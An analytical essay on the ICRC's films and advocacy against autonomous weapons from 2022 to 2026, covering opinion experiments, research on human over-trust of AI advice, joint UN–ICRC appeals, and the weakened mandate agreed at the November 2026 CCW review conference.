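Campaigners and their opponents have both assumed that frightening stories turn people against autonomous weapons. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results in Good Authority. They first asked half the sample which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, and then asked about autonomous weapons. The other half got the questions in the reverse order. Being reminded of the films and series made no significant difference overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased opposition among the most devoted fans.

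The experiment makes it unlikely that the label "killer robots" created the public's dislike of these weapons. It does not settle how watching a film affects people, because the researchers reminded participants of films rather than showing them one. In an experiment on robots in general, Appel and co-authors showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and showed others a different film. Those who saw the robot film afterwards had a clearer understanding of what humanoids are. Neither experiment used *Slaughterbots* or the ICRC's film.

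Information about errors has a much larger effect. *Algorithmic Aversion?* surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022, a month before the ICRC's short versions came out. Participants read about a planned strike on an insurgent camp in a village and chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. With no information about accuracy, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. When participants were told that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing it doubled. When they were told that the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to make that mistake, the odds rose about tenfold again. A larger advantage in accuracy had no significant further effect, so some people apparently objected for other reasons.

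A separate group of 300 people, who were given no figures, guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time and the remote-controlled one about 37%. Many people therefore already believe the 38-second version's claim about family cars. In a later experiment, people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about the risk of error, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*.

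These results show a risk in the ICRC's choice of argument. The longer version from July 2022 relies heavily on the danger of mistakes, which is what people care about most. But opposition based on that danger could fade quickly if a manufacturer produced convincing evidence that its weapon made fewer mistakes than people do. Such evidence would not weaken the moral claim at the start of the full film, although the study found only limited support for the idea that concern for human dignity makes people oppose these weapons.

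## Short clips, filmed statements and their use in advocacy, 2022 to 2026

The ICRC kept its December 2021 film in use by placing it alongside longer texts that make the same case. It added the film to the web page with its recommendations of 12 May 2021, between the text and the links to the full legal papers. The film also appears at the end of Davison's question-and-answer article, which he wrote after the recommendations. The article covers matters missing from the film's catalogue entry, such as who would explain why an autonomous weapon struck a civilian bus. Davison also warns that machine learning often produces a "black box" whose outputs people can hardly predict or explain, and that it may reproduce biases about race and gender.

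Both pages suit people who already want to know the ICRC's position, such as students, journalists and officials. This audience is narrower than the one Vox Media could offer in 2018, but probably more attentive.

### What the national societies did

The ICRC belongs to a wider movement that includes national societies, such as the Norwegian Red Cross, which have contacts in their own governments. On 3 February 2022 the ICRC and the Norwegian Red Cross held a workshop on autonomous weapons for these societies. The participants compared their lobbying and discussed whether the movement should adopt a common position.

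The societies mostly used conventional methods. According to the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022), they met foreign and defence ministries regularly, held public and private roundtables, ran training sessions and joined government working groups. Parliaments increasingly invited them to hearings. Their public outreach focused on young people. One society reported that it could not have had its dialogue with its government without the ICRC's 2021 position. Others said they had few resources.

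A short film could help most with outreach to young people, since ministries wanted detail. Neither the workshop summary nor the organisers' account, by Davison and Sverre in *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons*, mentions the film, which was then two months old. There appears to be no published evidence that national societies or teachers showed it. The workshop does show that the written recommendations were in practical use within nine months.

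### The clips of November 2024

The ICRC's next videos on the subject were two much shorter clips. It commissioned them from the production company Genis. Nicola Eva Fell, who had made the 2021 film, produced them with Christoph Hanger. The archive dates both to 1 November 2024 and lists English, French and German versions. Three catalogue numbers fall between those of the two clips, so the series may have included others, but a search of the archive finds none.

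The 28-second clip, *Unpredictable autonomous weapons must be prohibited*, has a square frame, a common format on social media. Its catalogue summary explains what "unpredictable" means, which is one improvement on the short versions of 2022. The ICRC applies the word there to weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain, while its 2021 recommendations use "and". Read strictly, the 2021 wording covers weapons that fail at least one of these three conditions, whereas the clip's wording covers only those that fail all three. Hardly any viewer would notice, and the ICRC surely did not intend a change, but diplomats negotiate such wording at length.

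More seriously, the summary ends by stating that "unpredictable AI processes" should not determine who lives or dies in a war zone. Like the short versions of 2022, this wording could leave viewers thinking that the ICRC would accept a predictable process. The mention of AI also narrows the subject. A weapon that fires at anything warm and moving needs no AI, but it can still be unpredictable in use because its user cannot know who will walk past.

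The other clip, *Humans must make life or death decisions in war, not AI algorithms*, lasts 12 seconds. In its summary, the ICRC says that humans over-trust AI, calls this "a well-studied phenomenon", and says that in war it can have devastating consequences, especially for civilians. Autonomous weapons do not appear in the title or the summary.

### From weapons to advice

Over-trust matters most when a machine gives advice and a person decides whether to follow it. A commander may trust an autonomous weapon too much when launching it, but after that nobody reviews its choice of target, so there is no later decision that over-trust could affect. The clip fits decision-support systems better, since these might suggest a building as a target and leave an officer to decide whether to strike.

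The ICRC had been working on such systems all year. In May 2024 the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian law, published a study that drew on two expert workshops, with contributions from Davison and his ICRC colleague Georgia Hinds. The study examined AI that supports decisions on the use of force, according to the Academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024). A day later Hinds and Gisel took part in a filmed ICRC roundtable, *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making* (2024), which runs for an hour and 17 minutes. In August Zhou and Greipl argued for systems that support people rather than replace them, in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) on the ICRC's law blog.

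Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, appears in the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in warfare*, a video dated 21 November 2024 that lasts 3 minutes and 44 seconds. Louis Mouchet filmed, edited and produced it. According to the catalogue summary, AI should "assist, not replace, human decision-making" and must always follow international humanitarian law. The second half of that summary is careless, because in the ICRC's own view the law binds people, not machines.

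The ICRC kept working on autonomous weapons after it took up military AI more broadly. In Swissinfo's *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024), Hinds was still pressing for a treaty by 2026. But the ICRC's questions and answers on military AI now list autonomous weapons as one use among several, alongside decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis.

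There were good reasons to widen the subject, since armies already use software to help find targets, and a person who approves its suggestions without thinking may protect civilians little better than an autonomous weapon would. But the videos no longer match the treaty campaign. The rules that the ICRC proposes cover only autonomous weapons, so a viewer alarmed by the 12-second clip could end up supporting a treaty that does not address the problem in the clip.

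### Do people over-trust AI?

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily "automation bias", and the ICRC is right that they have studied it for decades. It is less clear whether people in general over-trust AI, and the answer seems to depend on the task researchers give them.

The experiments closest to the clip support it. Holbrook and colleagues published them in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), less than two months before the clip's date. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave them random advice, and they could change their answers. The researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong, but they still reversed their decisions in most cases where it disagreed. Their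 accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

This is strong evidence that bad advice can ruin decent judgement, but weaker evidence about armies, because the participants were not trained operators and had only a fleeting memory to check the robot's advice against. An officer with live video, a map and ten minutes would be better able to judge such advice, while one with hundreds of suggested targets and a few seconds for each might not be.

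Experience with AI also affects how much people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or from AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The results don't support a blanket claim that humans over-trust AI, and they suggest that training could partly correct the problem.

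In the American survey *Algorithmic Aversion?*, few participants chose the autonomous drone when they knew nothing about its accuracy. This does not necessarily contradict the clip, because deciding in the abstract whether to use a machine is different from overruling one that has just given an answer. People may well reject autonomous weapons in a survey and still defer to the software when it is on the screen in front of them. The clip could have said "Humans often over-trust AI advice under pressure", which is accurate and short enough to fit into 12 seconds.

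The finding also complicates the ICRC's own case. The ICRC demands in the clip's title that humans make the decisions, but warns in the summary that humans defer to AI. If the warning is right, requiring a person's approval is not enough, and that person also needs time, independent information and real freedom to refuse. The finding weakens the best reply to Heller too, because a remote operator who hardly ever refuses to fire adds little.

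### Two appeals and a deadline

The ICRC kept pressing for a treaty on autonomous weapons while its videos moved towards AI in general. On 5 October 2023 Mirjana Spoljaric, who had succeeded Maurer as president, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, jointly called on world leaders to begin negotiations and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026" (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This gave the campaign a date by which to check whether states had acted, which the 2018 film and the 2021 recommendations had not done.

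In the UN General Assembly, 164 states voted for a resolution from Austria and 43 co-sponsors that stressed the urgent need to address autonomous weapons, though the vote did not commit them to any particular rule. When the expert group in Geneva resumed work under a new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, the ICRC told the group that it was optimistic about binding rules.

Negotiations had still not begun by 12 May 2025, exactly four years after the ICRC published its recommendations. Spoljaric addressed UN consultations on the weapons that day, and the ICRC's archive has the full text and a video lasting 3 minutes and 7 seconds. It is a diplomatic speech that begins "Excellencies, distinguished delegates" and has no worked example like the military vehicle and the civilian car. Spoljaric mentioned the joint appeal, but not its deadline, and praised the expert group's "rolling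 text", a draft that its chair kept revising, as a sound basis for negotiations.

The speech raised two questions that the catalogue entries for the earlier videos leave out: what would happen if armed groups acquired autonomous weapons, and how police forces might use them. Police work mostly falls under human rights law, so a treaty about armed conflict might not cover it. Spoljaric therefore urged states to look for a way forward "in the United Nations, in the CCW, and in other settings". Her language was less careful when she spoke of machines with the "power and discretion" to take lives, since the ICRC's lawyers say that machines lack discretion.

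The ICRC's tone hardened in its advocacy paper of June 2026. In 2021 it had warned that sensors and software "may tomorrow" control many weapons, but it now wrote that autonomous weapons "are already a reality" and were spreading fast. It also told manufacturers that early rules would help them avoid costly redesigns and legal risk. In response to the claim that new technology makes war more humane, it pointed to widespread devastation in the most technologically advanced conflicts. That devastation is a fair reason to doubt the claim, but it does not show that autonomy caused the harm or would have made it worse.

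On 25 August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people autonomously. This cautious wording fit the evidence, since experts still had no confirmed case. In the text published by the ICRC, they called the November conference the "clearest path available" to negotiations and asked for these to begin at once. Three years earlier they had wanted the negotiations finished by the end of 2026, but they now set no new deadline.

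The UN turned the press briefing on the appeal into an edited video of 3 minutes and 42 seconds, which broadcasters could use without restriction. The shot list in UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* has speakers, journalists and flags, but no simulated weapons. In the written story that accompanies the video, Gisel explains that after someone activates a weapon, a fighter may surrender or be wounded, civilians may enter the area, or the weapon may meet something nobody anticipated. The shot list includes two of his other remarks but not this one, which would have helped a general audience most. The appeal made international news the same day, and ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) put "killer robot" in its headline, a phrase the appeal does not use.

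### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026, when it adopted a report by consensus. According to a UN transcript, In den Bosch later presented the report to the committee preparing the conference. The ICRC had asked states to strengthen the draft, but Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes the adopted report as heavily watered down.

On 12 November, days before the conference opened, the ICRC (2026) published a last statement from its president, urging states not to hand the future of warfare to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the count of supporters halfway through the week. A clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year.

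Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the talks over the text then ran until early Saturday, 21 November. Løvold reconstructs how the central sentence shrank:

- By Thursday evening, delegates had put "consider and formulate" forward as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that almost nobody in the room seemed to understand.
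- Later drafts offered a plain protocol, and then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two in the morning the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The group's previous mandate, which the UN (2025) quotes, was to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument". The new mandate goes slightly further by letting the group write the instrument itself, but any state can still stop it from becoming law.

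The reasons for the opposition are only partly on record. Russia's head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, which explains a vote but is not an argument against a treaty. Løvold holds the United States jointly responsible for weakening the text, though he says Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the last hours. A sentence that delegates debated during the week is a better clue to the substance. Under it, the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". States that consider existing law sufficient could accept such a document, but it would not contain the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people unless they agreed that existing law already implies one.

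The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind *Slaughterbots*, called the result "an empty agreement". With less than six weeks of 2026 left, states had not begun the negotiations that the first joint appeal had wanted them to conclude by then.

Davison had written in his article that the ICRC was confident of new rules because more states were ready for them and some former opponents were becoming more open. He was right that support had grown. But the forum works by consensus, so a larger majority does not help unless the last objectors change their minds, and public films have little influence on a delegation waiting for instructions from Moscow.

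A majority of states could write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with landmines and cluster munitions. Panellists at the 2022 workshop had already raised this possibility. One national society asked about non-binding measures, since the states developing the weapons might stay away from treaty talks. The panellists replied that such measures could complement a treaty but not replace it, and that widely accepted treaties can also influence countries that do not join at the outset. Løvold concludes that states will have to look outside the CCW.

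The ICRC has not publicly given up on the governments that objected. On 24 November, three days after the conference ended, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council, where Russia and the United States are permanent members, that no weapon or technology should put fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026).
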